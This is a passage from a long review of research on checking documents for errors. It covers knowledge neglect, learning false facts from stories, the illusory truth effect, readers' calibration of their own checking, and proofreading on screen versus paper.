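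The index works only if the checker recognises that two names refer to the same thing. An entry such as "people who completed the first survey" is safer than "sample", and makes it harder to dismiss 240 as the size of a different group. Numbers in charts need entries too. For claims without numbers, the checker could list the few statements the report's conclusions depend on and search the document for the main words in each and their synonyms.

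## False statements that readers could have rejected

To reject a false statement that agrees with everything else in a report, such as "the Atlantic is the world's largest ocean", readers have to compare it with something they already know. An index doesn't help with this, because it is for comparing one page of the report with another. Psychologists call the failure to use what one already knows *knowledge neglect*.

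In knowledge neglect, a reader misses an error despite knowing the correct fact. The Moses illusion is knowledge neglect during reading, and most experiments on it measure only whether readers notice the error. Other experiments also test what people believe afterwards, because a reader who does not reject a false statement may learn it.

### Learning errors from stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing facts about the real world, then take a general-knowledge test after a short delay. In the usual version of this design, each fact appears in a correct, misleading or neutral form. For example, a character might want to cross "the Pacific, the world's largest ocean", "the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean", or just "the world's largest ocean". The neutral form gives a baseline error rate, and people who have read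 the misleading form answer "Atlantic" more often than that baseline.

*Credible narrators and misinformed readers* (Houghton, Poirier and Klin, 2022) lists about a dozen publications with results of this kind, though most came from the research groups of Elizabeth Marsh and David Rapp. Houghton's team found the effect again, as did Houts (2021) in *Facts from Fiction*, a master's thesis at the University of Arkansas.

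Someone who writes "Atlantic" on the test may only be reporting what the story said, without believing it, so researchers ask people to answer according to the real world, or to leave a question blank if they don't know. Marsh and colleagues also asked where people had learned their answers. People correctly traced the errors to the stories, but often believed they had also known them before reading, even when they were unlikely to have come across them anywhere else.

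To tell whether readers failed to use what they knew or never knew it, researchers also have to establish what each person knew beforehand. Testing people just before the story would remind them of the right answers, and testing them afterwards would misclassify anyone who had replaced a right answer with the story's error. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) avoided both problems by asking the questions two weeks before people read the stories. On the later test, people repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had first answered correctly, including those they had answered with the highest confidence. Reading an error did as much harm when people had known the fact as when they had not.

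### Fact-checking a 19-page story

The experiments most like checking a document used a story of about 7,100 words. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) describes the story, whose characters discuss 16 topics, such as whether seat belts save lives and whether mental illness is contagious. Each of the 28 students read a version with false claims about roughly half the topics. Other students, asked to choose between the true and false versions of each claim, had picked the true one 92% of the time.

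After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, the readers judged whether statements about these topics were true in everyday life. They were wrong 29% of the time when the story had given the false version and 15% when it had given the true one, compared with 14% for students who had read an unrelated story. The error rate therefore about doubled after reading false claims, with no measurable benefit from reading true ones. The story contained eight false claims, so each reader gave about one extra wrong answer on average.

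The team then asked another 28 students to correct anything in the story they believed was inaccurate. They edited an average of 4.25 of the eight false claims (53%) and about one of the eight true ones. Some may have noticed a false claim but left it alone because a character made it, and characters can be wrong without the story being inaccurate. The students later misjudged 11% of the claims they had edited and 26% of those they had missed, close to the 29% for students who had only read the story.

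A third experiment compared three randomly assigned groups of 32 students. One group only read the story, one highlighted false claims and one corrected them. This time the characters gave no reasons for their claims, which shortened the story to about 5,600 words.

| Group | False claims marked | Wrong after true claims | Wrong after false claims | Wrong after false claims they marked | Wrong after false claims they missed | Reading time |
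|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | – | 9% | 20% | – | – | 19.7 min |
| Highlighting | 61% | 13% | 13% | 2% | 23% | 22.9 min |
| Correcting | 71% | 10% | 9% | 4% | 27% | 24.1 min |

Students who corrected claims caught 71% of the false ones, against 53% in the previous experiment, perhaps because a false claim is easier to spot without an argument to support it. The two experiments used different students and slightly different rules for counting marks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would be worthwhile because false claims in real reports usually come with supporting arguments.

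Students may have marked the false claims they were surest about, which they would probably have judged correctly on the test anyway. But that alone would not explain why the two groups that marked claims were wrong less often overall than the group that only read, so looking for errors did protect them. The difference between highlighting and correcting was too small to show that one works better.

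Rapp and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on catching the particular error, and that a critical attitude is not enough by itself. Their evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Students probably knew least about the claims they missed, so we would expect a high error rate on those claims even if a critical attitude helped a little with every claim.

Correcting the story took students 23% longer than reading it, at about 230 words a minute instead of 285. The extra time does not seem to explain the benefit, which remained significant after the researchers adjusted for reading time.

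### Warnings, attention and refreshed knowledge

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio gave students a general warning that the stories contained errors, but the students repeated just as many. Simpler stories, written for eleven-year-olds, did not help either, although they should have left readers more capacity to notice mistakes. The students repeated fewer errors only when they had to report them while reading. Even then, they repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged, according to Dreyer (2013), who summarises the study on a blog about the psychology of fiction.

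Paying closer attention to a story can lead readers to repeat more of its errors. When Fazio and Marsh (2008) presented stories more slowly, to give people time to notice the errors, people repeated more of them. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (2011), Eslick, Fazio and Marsh pointed readers to the statements they needed to evaluate, and these readers also repeated more errors later. Reading the stories more than once did not help either. People seem to have used the extra time and attention to take in the statements, not to compare them with what they knew. They did repeat fewer errors when Fazio and Marsh made them say whether each sentence contained one.

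A proofreader who slows down over an important paragraph may therefore remember its mistakes better without catching more of them. Proofreaders need to be told to decide whether each claim is true.

In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, people who read the correct facts a few minutes before the stories were less likely to repeat the errors, but people who had to recall the same facts gained no protection. The researchers suggest that recalling a fact might make people learn related misinformation more readily. Fact-checking also requires people to recall what they know, yet it helps. The difference may be that fact-checkers recall the fact while looking at the false statement, so they notice the conflict.

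The practical equivalent for someone about to check a report would be to read a sheet of established facts on the subject first. The sheet could protect only against errors about those facts.

Expertise gives partial protection against the Moses illusion, as described earlier. Fazio and colleagues found that already knowing the facts gave people no such protection, perhaps because answering a quiz question takes much less knowledge than being an expert in a field.

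### Who makes the claim, and how plausible it is

In a study by Houghton and colleagues, some narrators described themselves as responsible people with excellent memories, and others as forgetful and undependable. Readers repeated more errors from the credible narrators but remembered true facts equally well from both.

Houts tried to make narrators seem unreliable by having them state obvious falsehoods early in the story, such as that the Pilgrims sailed on the Titanic. Readers repeated a later error just as often, but they learned less from a later true statement. Similarly, a checker who finds an obvious error on page 2 may become suspicious of the whole report without getting better at telling which of its claims are false. This evidence comes from one thesis, and readers who didn't notice the early falsehoods had no reason to distrust the narrator.

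Houts also found that people repeated subtle errors (Saturn is the largest planet) more than blatant ones (Pluto is the largest planet).

Most of these experiments used fiction. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* describes how this could exaggerate the effect or hide part of it. Readers absorbed in a story may make less use of what they know, but they may also concentrate on the plot and forget incidental facts. Rapp and colleagues cite studies that found the same kind of learning from films and expository texts, so it does not depend on fiction. Since people learn more errors from narrators they trust, a report by an apparently competent author could well mislead them more than a story does.

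### Why knowledge does not protect

One explanation is that people take statements in passively and don't search their memory unless they are asked to judge whether a statement is true. This would explain why general warnings fail and sentence-by-sentence checking works. It does not explain why people who had recalled the right answer minutes earlier still repeated the error.

Rapp and colleagues favour the explanation that memories compete. Reading that Louisville is the capital of Kentucky creates a new memory beside the old one of Frankfort. When readers are later asked for the capital, both memories come back, and they may answer Louisville because that memory is more recent or more familiar. This explains why slower presentation does harm, since more time produces a stronger new memory, and why catching an error helps, since the new memory then includes the correction.

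In a 2007 study by Appel and Richter, false claims in a story became more persuasive over two weeks. If recency were the main reason for the effect, it should have faded as the new memory did. Readers may have forgotten that the claims came from fiction sooner than they forgot the claims themselves. Houghton and colleagues say that people usually store information without its source. But loss of the source is not the whole explanation, because readers in the original experiments could still trace many of their errors to the stories.

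A third explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which people process a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) points out that this habit is often reasonable, because fluent statements tend to be true. It misleads people when the ease comes only from repetition.

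### Repeated statements seem truer

Psychologists call the tendency to believe repeated statements the *illusory truth effect*. In a typical experiment, people see a list of statements and later rate the truth of some of them along with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. False statements gained about as much from repetition as true ones.

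In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) found that repetition increased belief both immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Hassan and Barber found that belief kept increasing with up to 27 showings.

Most of these studies used statements whose truth people were unlikely to know, but the effect also occurs when they know better. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, people rated repeated statements as truer even when a separate test showed that they knew the facts. The researchers' model of the responses suggests that people sometimes rely on fluency even when they have the relevant knowledge. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar effect among people who endorse climate science. However, Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably increase belief in extremely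 implausible statements.

What people do when they first see a statement makes a large difference:

| At first exposure | Size of the repetition effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| People read or listened passively | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| Experimenters indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 |

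Most of the effect disappeared when people judged truth from the start, and people told that a statement was false later rated it as less true than a new one. General warnings that some statements might be false did not significantly change the size of the effect (0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without). These figures come from different studies that also differed in other ways, but the advantage of judging truth remained when Ye and colleagues allowed for those differences. In the story experiments, too, a verdict on the particular statement protected readers and a general warning did not.

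A false claim in a long report may appear in the summary, the chapter that supports it and the conclusion, usually in different words. Rewording does not seem to weaken the effect of repetition on belief. The effect size was 0.63 for reworded statements and 0.36 for exact repetitions, though only 16 results involved rewording and the difference was not significant. A checker who reads the summary for orientation and starts checking at the detailed chapters will therefore meet the summary's claims there for the second time, when they already seem a little truer.

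Checking the summary's claims first would avoid this, but according to Ye and colleagues, the benefit of an initial truth judgement seems to disappear after about two days. Someone who checks a report over a week would do better to write down a verdict on each important claim, and the reason for it, than to rely on remembering that a claim looked doubtful.

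## Readers' confidence in their own checking

A written verdict on each claim records what a checker decided, but not how well they checked. After finishing a long report, a checker has to decide whether to hand it over or recheck part of it, and that decision depends on how well they think they have done.

### Calibration and relative accuracy

*Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches their performance. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* (2025) defines it as the relationship between readers' confidence in their knowledge and what they can show they know. A well-calibrated proofreader who believes they have caught 80% of the errors in each of several texts will have caught about 80% on average.

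*Relative accuracy* is the ability to tell texts apart, giving higher ratings to the ones understood or checked better. Psychologists usually measure it with a correlation called *gamma*. As *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention* explains, the calculation compares texts in pairs. A pair is concordant (C) if the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and discordant (D) if it has the lower score. Then

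gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

which is 1 when every pair is in the right order and about 0 when the ratings are guesses.

Suppose that Rosa and Ben check the same five chapters, each with ten planted errors, and happen to find the same number in each. Afterwards they estimate what share they caught:

| Chapter | Errors caught | Rosa's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 55% |
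| 2 | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 84% | 60% |

Rosa's estimates are 24 points too high on average, but she orders all ten pairs of chapters correctly, so her gamma is 1. Ben's average is exactly right, but he orders only five pairs correctly, so his gamma is 0. If each had time to reread one chapter, Rosa would choose chapter 1, where six errors remain, and Ben would choose chapter 5, where two remain. However, Rosa might not reread anything, because she thinks even her worst chapter went fairly well. Calibration helps a checker decide whether to check again, while relative accuracy helps them choose which chapter to check.

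### Judging one's own comprehension

Most of the research is about understanding a text, not finding errors in it. It is still relevant to proofreading, because readers who wrongly believe they have understood a section have no reason to go back to it. The students who missed contradictions and then rated the text as understood made this mistake.

In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), Glenberg and Epstein describe three experiments they published in 1985. People read 15 short texts on different subjects. For each text, they rated their confidence that they could use its main principle to judge whether an inference was correct, then judged one such inference. The correlation between confidence and success did not differ significantly from zero in any of the experiments. Glenberg and Epstein called this correlation "calibration", but it measures what is now called relative accuracy.

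Later studies found a weak relationship. *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yang Chunliang and colleagues, summarised by Beijing Normal University (BNU, 2022), covered 115 studies with 15,889 participants and found a correlation of 0.18 for people who had received no help. If we treat these figures as gammas, readers put about 59% to 62% of pairs of texts in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

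A single true-or-false question is a crude measure of understanding, so the correlations could be low even if readers judged themselves well. But once Glenberg and Epstein's readers had answered a question, they could judge quite well whether their answer was right, so the questions were at least somewhat reliable. *Metacomprehension*, a review of more than two decades of research, also finds that people judge their understanding poorly, but argues that the usual research method may limit their accuracy.

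The standard explanation is that people can't observe their own understanding directly and have to infer it from signs. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987), in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*, concluded that readers probably judge their familiarity with the subject instead of what they learned from the text itself. Readers may also go by how interesting or long a text was, how easily it read or how many details they remember. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people judge how much they have learned by how much effort they feel, although effort is only indirectly related to results. A checker who goes by ease will therefore tend to trust the pages that read smoothly, however well they checked them.

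Knowing the subject can make readers worse at judging their own understanding. Glenberg and Epstein had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics and music theory read 16 short texts on each subject. Students with more physics courses were more confident about the physics texts but worse at telling which ones they had understood. The study measured this ability with gamma. On the physics texts, a regression predicted a gamma of 0.37 for a student with no physics courses. The predicted gamma fell by about 0.12 with each course, reaching zero after about three. For music courses and music texts, it fell by only about 0.03 per course.

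The same students could predict fairly well which subject they would do better in. Glenberg and Epstein suggest that people rated themselves as experts or non-experts in a subject and gave similar ratings to every text in it. A pharmacologist checking a drug report may therefore be right to trust their reading of the pharmacology more than their reading of the economics, but have little idea which pharmacology sections they read badly.

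Readers may find it especially hard to judge which chapters of a report they have understood better, because chapters often overlap in content. *Conceptual overlap among texts impedes comprehension monitoring* (2023) describes two studies in which people read sets of texts that overlapped a little or a lot. Relative accuracy was at its usual low level for sets with little overlap and significantly lower for sets with a lot.

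### Estimating how many errors one has caught

In *Metacognition and proofreading*, Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2017) asked 62 people, half of them about 20 years old and half about 78, to predict what share of errors they would catch when proofreading and then to estimate what share they had caught. Participants checked two passages of about 236 words, with three minutes for each. Each passage had 16 errors: short misspelled words, long misspelled words, words that sounded like the right one ("piece" for "peace") and grammar errors.

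Participants predicted they would find 65% of the errors, found 53% and afterwards estimated they had found 66%. On average, they thought they had found between ten and eleven of the 16 errors, but they had found between eight and nine. The two age groups were about equally good at finding errors and at judging their own performance. Individual estimates were off by about 21 points on average. This is more than the 12-point gap between the averages, so some people presumably rated themselves too low.

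The estimates were no more accurate after the task than before it. If people had sensed what they were missing, their estimates should have fallen by about 12 points, but they rose by one. People did not improve on the second passage either, but nobody had told them how they did on the first. They gave only one estimate per passage, which hides large differences between types of error. They found about 71% of the short misspelled words but only 38% of the grammar errors, so anyone who judged their work by the misspellings would have been far too confident about the grammar.

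In a follow-up, 31 younger adults did the same task on a computer. They found fewer errors than the younger adults who had worked on paper, but the two groups were about equally well calibrated. If the screen readers had given the same estimates as the paper readers, the gap between estimate and result would probably have been wider on the screen, so they may have noticed they were doing worse. However, Hargis and colleagues do not report the screen readers' estimates, and the groups were small enough that a modest difference in calibration could have gone undetected.

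Software inspectors have done better. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tested 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Each used a checklist of 27 questions to check 375 to 666 lines of code containing 8 to 11 known defects, then estimated the share they had found. That share can be used to estimate the total number of defects. For example, if someone has found 15 defects and thinks that is 75% of them, the estimated total is 20, with five left to find.

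The median error in these totals was zero, and half of the developers gave totals between 25% too low and 21% too high. Those with more experience of the programming language or the type of software were not detectably more accurate, though 30 people are too few to rule out a difference.

An error in the estimated total becomes proportionally larger in the estimate of how many defects are left. Suppose code has ten defects, and a developer finds five but estimates the total at 7.5. The estimated total is 25% too low, but the estimate of defects left is 50% too low, because the developer expects 2.5 more when there are five. The method also limits how far estimates can fall short, because the estimated total can't be lower than the number already found.

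Each developer in El Emam and colleagues' study made an estimate for only one piece of code, so the result shows calibration across the group but not whether a developer could tell their good checks from their poor ones. The developers had also just had a lesson on the principles of inspection. If they were taught that inspections typically find a little over half of the defects, a developer could have made a close estimate by repeating that figure.

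That would not explain an earlier result by Selby, which El Emam and colleagues quote. In 1985 he found a correlation of 0.57 between the share of a program's faults people thought they had found and the share they had actually found. The correlation was 0.79 for those who had read the code instead of running tests on it. If everyone had repeated the same figure, there would have been no correlation. But these correlations compare different people, and a person may know that they are a good code reader without knowing which file they read badly. Statistical methods, described later, don't rely on anyone's confidence because they estimate the remaining defects from the overlap between several inspectors' findings.

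### Seeing the hits and not the misses

Readers can count the errors they found but not the ones they missed, so they have only part of the evidence they need to judge their own checking. Jarrett (2005), in *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns*, describes a study in which Caputo and Dunning gave hundreds of students tasks such as finding grammatical errors in a passage. The students rated their performance first knowing only which errors they had found, and again after learning which ones they had missed. The second ratings were far more accurate. The improvement is unsurprising, since the students had by then been told most of the answer, but it fits the idea that their first ratings were poor because they didn't know what they had missed.

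Finding many errors can be a bad sign. A proofreader who catches half of the errors in any text would find 5 of the 10 errors in one report and 20 of the 40 in another. The second check feels more productive, but it leaves 20 errors in the report, compared with 5 after the first. El Emam and colleagues warn that inspectors who report many defects that are not real may also become too confident, although the developers in their own study reported few.

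The proofreaders tested by Hargis and colleagues barely raised their estimates after finding eight or nine errors, which is evidence against a strong version of this argument. Finding errors may simply have left their initial confidence uncorrected. Researchers could test this directly by planting few errors in one version of a text and many in another, then asking readers what share they had caught. If finding errors raises confidence, readers of the version with more errors should give higher estimates even when they catch the same share.

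### What improves the judgement

Several activities help people tell which texts they have understood. Across 17 publications with 2,236 students, they raised the average correlation between predicted and actual understanding from 0.14 to 0.41, an improvement of 0.46 standard deviations:

| Activity | Gain in relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expecting questions that require inference, after seeing samples | Large |
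| Completing a diagram of the text after a delay | Medium to large |
| Writing a summary after a delay | Medium |
| Drawing a map of the concepts while reading | Medium, but not quite significant |
| Listing keywords after a delay | Small to medium |
| Reading the text twice | Small to medium |
| Explaining the text to oneself while reading | Not reliable |

By the usual convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Most of the differences between the activities were too uncertain to rank them. The result for self-explanation comes from only two studies, one with a clear benefit and the other with none.

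The delay matters because readers forget the exact wording of a text faster than its overall meaning. Someone who summarises a chapter immediately can repeat phrases without understanding them, but an hour later they need to have grasped the argument. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes an experiment in which listing keywords after a delay raised adults' gamma from 0.27 to 0.70. The pooled gain for keywords is smaller, so 0.70 is probably at the high end of the range.

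Writing summaries and keywords improved people's judgement of what they had understood, but not their understanding. It can therefore help a checker only if the checker acts on that judgement. After finishing a report, a checker could write down each chapter's main claim and its evidence from memory, then reread the chapters where this was difficult. This should help the checker find errors of meaning, but it would not reveal misspellings.

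Readers can also find out what they know by answering questions. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues found that people judged their own understanding better after a test, because attempting the questions gave them feedback.

Other kinds of feedback have worked less reliably. In Hepner, Oudman and colleagues' *Improving (meta)comprehension*, model answers improved students' understanding but not their judgement of it. Janssen and Lazonder (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving*, report mixed results from telling students how accurate their performance and judgements had been. Across 35 studies of various interventions, the average gain was only 0.25 standard deviations. Caputo and Dunning's students judged their performance on a task better once they knew what they had missed, but they might not have judged the next task any better.

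Planted errors would give checkers the most direct feedback. A colleague could insert 20 errors into a report, keep a list and afterwards show the checker which ones they missed. Catching 12 would give a detection rate of 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. That range is too wide to detect a 12-point overestimate like the one in Hargis and colleagues' study, so the colleague would have to combine results from several reports, counting each type of error separately.

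## Reading on screen and on paper

Guides to proofreading often advise people to print a document before checking it, on the assumption that they miss more errors on a screen. However, much of the research quoted in support of this advice is about comprehension. Comprehension studies ask questions after people have read a text, while proofreading studies count the errors people find. The results can differ, since people checking a page for spelling remember less of its content than people reading it normally. Results for reading speed can differ from both. *Reading and skimming from computer screens and books* (1991) describes a 1982 study in which Muter and colleagues had people read for two hours from a book or an early screen. Reading was 28.5% slower on the screen, but comprehension was just as good.

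### Finding errors

In 2022 Sylvia Vitello reviewed the experiments on proofreading for Cambridge Assessment. She found 13 articles that compared screen with paper directly, and could get hold of 12 of them. They reported 26 experiments, published between 1983 and 2017. This table sorts them by result:

| Result | Accuracy, before 2000 | Accuracy, after 2000 | Speed, before 2000 | Speed, after 2000 |
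|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper better in some or all comparisons | 6 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| No significant difference | 11 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Screen better | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiments | 18 | 7 | 19 | 5 |

After 2000, people no longer read more slowly on screen than on paper, but the results for accuracy were mixed throughout. The one early result in favour of screens came from a comparison with badly printed paper, on which people found only 42% of the errors.

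Early screens probably slowed people down because the letters were hard to read. In 1987, Gould and colleagues at IBM had nine people proofread from a printed page, a screen and a photograph of the same screen. They read 222 words a minute from the page, 176 from the photograph and 165 from the screen. The photograph was on paper and still slowed them almost as much as the screen did, so most of the slowdown came from how the text looked. They found 85% of the errors on the page, 82% on the photograph and 69% on the screen, so poor lettering doesn't explain why they missed more on the screen. In a later experiment by the same team, smoothing the jagged edges of the letters raised reading speed on screen from 240 to 252 words a minute, not significantly below the 262 on paper.

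The seven experiments since 2000 come from only four articles. Köpper, Mayr and Buchner ran four of the experiments and found no difference in accuracy between screen and paper. The other three articles, including one by Hargis and colleagues, each reported that people caught more errors on paper.

In the experiments described in Köpper's doctoral thesis, *Lesen am Bildschirm* (2015), each person's main score came from only one medium, because people who try both may put more effort into the one that feels harder, which would hide a real difference. In the first experiment, described earlier, 136 people looked for misspellings and grammar errors in seven short stories, on a laptop or on paper, and called out each one they found. The screen group scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, which was not significant. In the second, 158 people proofread 21 stories, and the difference was less than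 0.01 standard deviations. The pooled results make an advantage for paper of more than about 0.2 standard deviations unlikely for this task.

People still preferred paper, by 80% to 7% after the first experiment, and in the first three experiments they reported more eyestrain after reading on the screen. Dimming the screen to the brightness of paper did not help. In the fourth experiment the team laid a tablet at the same shallow slope as the paper, and the difference in eyestrain disappeared. The slope may matter because people look straight ahead at an upright screen, which exposes more of the eye to the air and dries it faster. But the team changed the device as well as the slope, so the slope may not be the cause. The discomfort may explain why many proofreaders believe they do worse on screen.

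Shibata, Takano and Tano (2015) gave 24 Japanese readers one-page newspaper columns with a limit of four minutes. Each column had five errors of meaning, such as "increased" for "decreased". The readers found about 60% of the errors on paper and 50% on a tablet. Each reader had ten errors to find in each medium, so the difference was about one error per reader.

People may have proofread worse on the tablet because they could not touch the text freely. On paper, they often pointed at words or ran a finger or pen along a line. They did this less on the tablet, where a touch could move or enlarge the page. Those who touched the text more also found more errors, with a correlation of 0.45. The same people then proofread on paper under different rules. They found fewer errors when they were not allowed to touch the page, but being allowed to write on it made no further difference. The tablet's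 touch controls could therefore explain part of the loss, and locking the page in place might prevent that part.

The paper advantage in the third study, by Wharton-Michael (2008), has a similar problem. Students, most of them in journalism, had eight minutes to correct each of two newspaper articles of about 550 words, with 17 errors per article. They caught an average of 9.8 errors on paper and 7.8 on screen. Most of the difference came from an article about smoking (10.5 against 7.3), while the gap for an article about the music industry was small and not significant. Students working on paper wrote their corrections by hand, while those working on screen used track changes in Microsoft Word, which may have taken some of their time or attention.

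Köpper's team used short stories and the other three used factual texts, so screens may do more harm when people check factual material. But the older experiments don't fit this explanation, because Gould's team mostly used newspaper and magazine articles and seldom found a difference in accuracy. The types of error don't explain the pattern either, because Wharton-Michael's students, like Köpper's participants, looked mainly for surface errors. Köpper's experiments are the strongest of the recent ones, with more than 60 people in each group and the same way of reporting errors in both media. They suggest that a modern screen makes little or no difference to catching misspellings and grammar errors in short texts.

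It is unknown how far this applies to a long report. In every experiment since 2000 except Wharton-Michael's, people had two to four minutes per text. Köpper's longest sessions included 63 minutes of reading, but the texts were separate stories, and nobody had to remember one while reading the next. None of the recent experiments had people compare a number on page 3 with one on page 31, a task where the difference between turning pages and scrolling should matter most.

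### Understanding the text

The results for comprehension are more consistent. Delgado, Vargas and colleagues (2018), in *Don't throw away your printed books*, combined 54 experiments from 2000 to 2017 with more than 170,000 participants. Readers understood more on paper, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which means a randomly chosen paper reader would outscore a randomly chosen screen reader about 56% of the time. A 2019 meta-analysis by Clinton found a similar advantage of 0.25 and no reliable difference in reading time. *Relation between digital tool practices in the language arts classroom* (2022) cites two other meta-analyses that also slightly favour paper.

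In Delgado and colleagues' data, paper's advantage was greater when readers had a time limit, and it appeared with informational texts but not with stories alone. Both conditions apply to someone checking a report to a deadline. However, *The screen inferiority depends on test format in reasoning and meta-reasoning tasks* (2023) reports an experiment that found no significant difference between the media under a time limit among people who strongly preferred paper. *Digital versus Paper Reading* (2023), a systematic review, lists several experiments that found no difference and others in which paper was ahead by 0.15 to 0.44 standard deviations.

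An advantage of 0.21 standard deviations would be modest even if it carried over fully to finding errors. If readers' detection rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the advantage is about two points, or one more error found in every 50. In Harris and Perfetti's experiment, telling readers to put errors before content raised detection of misspellings by 13 points. Comprehension results are also a better guide to errors of meaning than to misspellings, which a reader can find without following the argument.

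### Three explanations

According to the *shallowing hypothesis*, people are used to reading quickly and casually on screens and do the same with texts that need more care. An experiment with 59 middle-school students, reported in *Middle-schoolers' reading and lexical-semantic processing depth* (2024), supports it. After reading a passage in print or on screen, the students judged whether single words were related to it, while electrodes recorded a brain response called the N400, which is larger for words that don't fit their context. The response to moderately related words resembled the response to closely related words after print, but resembled the response to unrelated words after screen reading. The researchers concluded that the students had processed the printed passages more deeply.

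Other evidence is less favourable to the hypothesis. An earlier study of eye movements and brain activity found no difference between media in young adults. In the same study, older adults looked at words more briefly on a tablet than on paper and showed fewer signs of effort. Shallow reading should also be faster, but Clinton's meta-analysis did not find that people read faster on screen. Perhaps people spend as much time reading on screen but use that time less well, though reading times alone can't establish that.

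The second explanation is overconfidence, which can keep readers from going back to what they missed. Clinton found that people judged their own comprehension slightly more accurately on paper. According to Cambridge Assessment, the proofreaders tested by Hargis and colleagues caught fewer errors on screen than on paper but rated their own accuracy about the same. This suggests that screens may make proofreaders overconfident too, but the evidence is weak, because the groups were small and Hargis and colleagues themselves reported no clear difference in calibration.

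The third explanation is that readers lose their sense of place. Someone reading a printed report may remember that a figure was near the top of a left-hand page, about a third of the way through. Scrolling moves the text, so a sentence has no fixed position to remember. *Screen vs. paper* (2015), based on a conference session about reading and learning, gives the lack of such landmarks as one reason even people who prefer screens sometimes go back to paper.

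*Reading linear texts on paper versus computer screen* (2013) reports a Norwegian experiment in which 72 tenth-graders read two texts of 1,400 to 2,000 words, either in print or as PDF files. The print group understood the texts better, which would fit the idea that screen readers lose their sense of where they are in a text. But the experiment did not measure whether the students knew where things were in the text, and shallower reading on screen would produce the same result.

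A more direct test with a longer text, *Comparing Comprehension of a Long Text* (2019), had 50 people spend about an hour reading a 28-page mystery story in a printed book or on a Kindle. The two groups did equally well on most tests, but those who had read the book were better on questions about the order and timing of events. Scrolling can't be the cause, because a Kindle shows whole pages. The researchers suggest that holding a book helps, because readers can feel how many pages they have turned and how many are left.

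This result matters for catching contradictions between distant pages. A reader who half remembers a different figure has to find it again, and is more likely to look if the search takes only a few seconds. The Kindle readers understood the story no worse than the others, so they might have noticed as many contradictions but taken longer to confirm them.

Notes in the margin give readers another way to find their place. Shiell, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Extended essay marking on screen*, argue that readers understand a text better when they can move around it easily and annotate it, and that screens do not reproduce either well. They studied examiners marking long essays, who may need to return to an earlier page several times before settling on a mark.

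### Checking a long document on screen

In most of these experiments, people reading on screen could not use a spell checker or search for a word, and in most of the proofreading studies they reported errors aloud. Cambridge Assessment recommends exploring what screen tools can add instead of trying to make the screen work like a page.

Search is the most useful of these tools for finding contradictions, because the checker has to remember less. A checker who meets "240 participants" on page 31 can search for "participants" and look at every other mention in a minute or two, without remembering that page 3 gave a different number. But search finds only the words the checker types, so it will miss "respondents" and "the sample", as well as numbers inside a chart that the author pasted in as an image. The checker can use the index of quantities described earlier to choose search terms, and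 searching saves much of the page-turning.

Two windows can show page 3 and page 31 at the same time, so the checker can compare the numbers without having to remember either. Loose sheets of paper also allow this, and may work better. In another experiment by Shibata's group, people laid out and moved documents more quickly on paper than on a computer, partly because they could use both hands. Two windows have a clearer advantage when the checker also needs to search one of the documents, such as a long source or a table of data.

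Zooming in makes a dense table easier to read, but some PDFs blur when enlarged, and readers lose a page's landmarks when it no longer fits on the screen. Showing one whole page at a time restores some of them. Software that hides all but a few lines might work like a finger moving along the text. None of the experiments measured how many more errors people find with any of these tools.

People seem to use help more when it is close by. According to *Digital versus Paper Reading*, students who read in an online program with built-in explanations of difficult words did better on vocabulary questions than students who read on paper or in a PDF. Those two groups also had explanations but seldom used them. Checkers may likewise be more willing to look up a doubtful figure if the source is one click away, though a browser offers more distractions than a printed page.

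Printing the whole report is unlikely to help much with misspellings, since Köpper's team found that readers did no worse at catching them on screen, and a spell checker will catch most nonwords either way. The case for printing the pages with the main argument is stronger, especially when time is short. The expected gain is small, but a few sheets cost little, and the proofreader can still search the full document on screen.

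## Inspection methods: reading rate, checklists and assigned perspectives

Software engineers can measure how well people check documents without planting errors in them. Errors that readers miss in a program often turn up later, in testing or in use, so researchers can estimate the share the readers caught. The true share is usually somewhat lower, because nobody counts the missed errors that never cause trouble.

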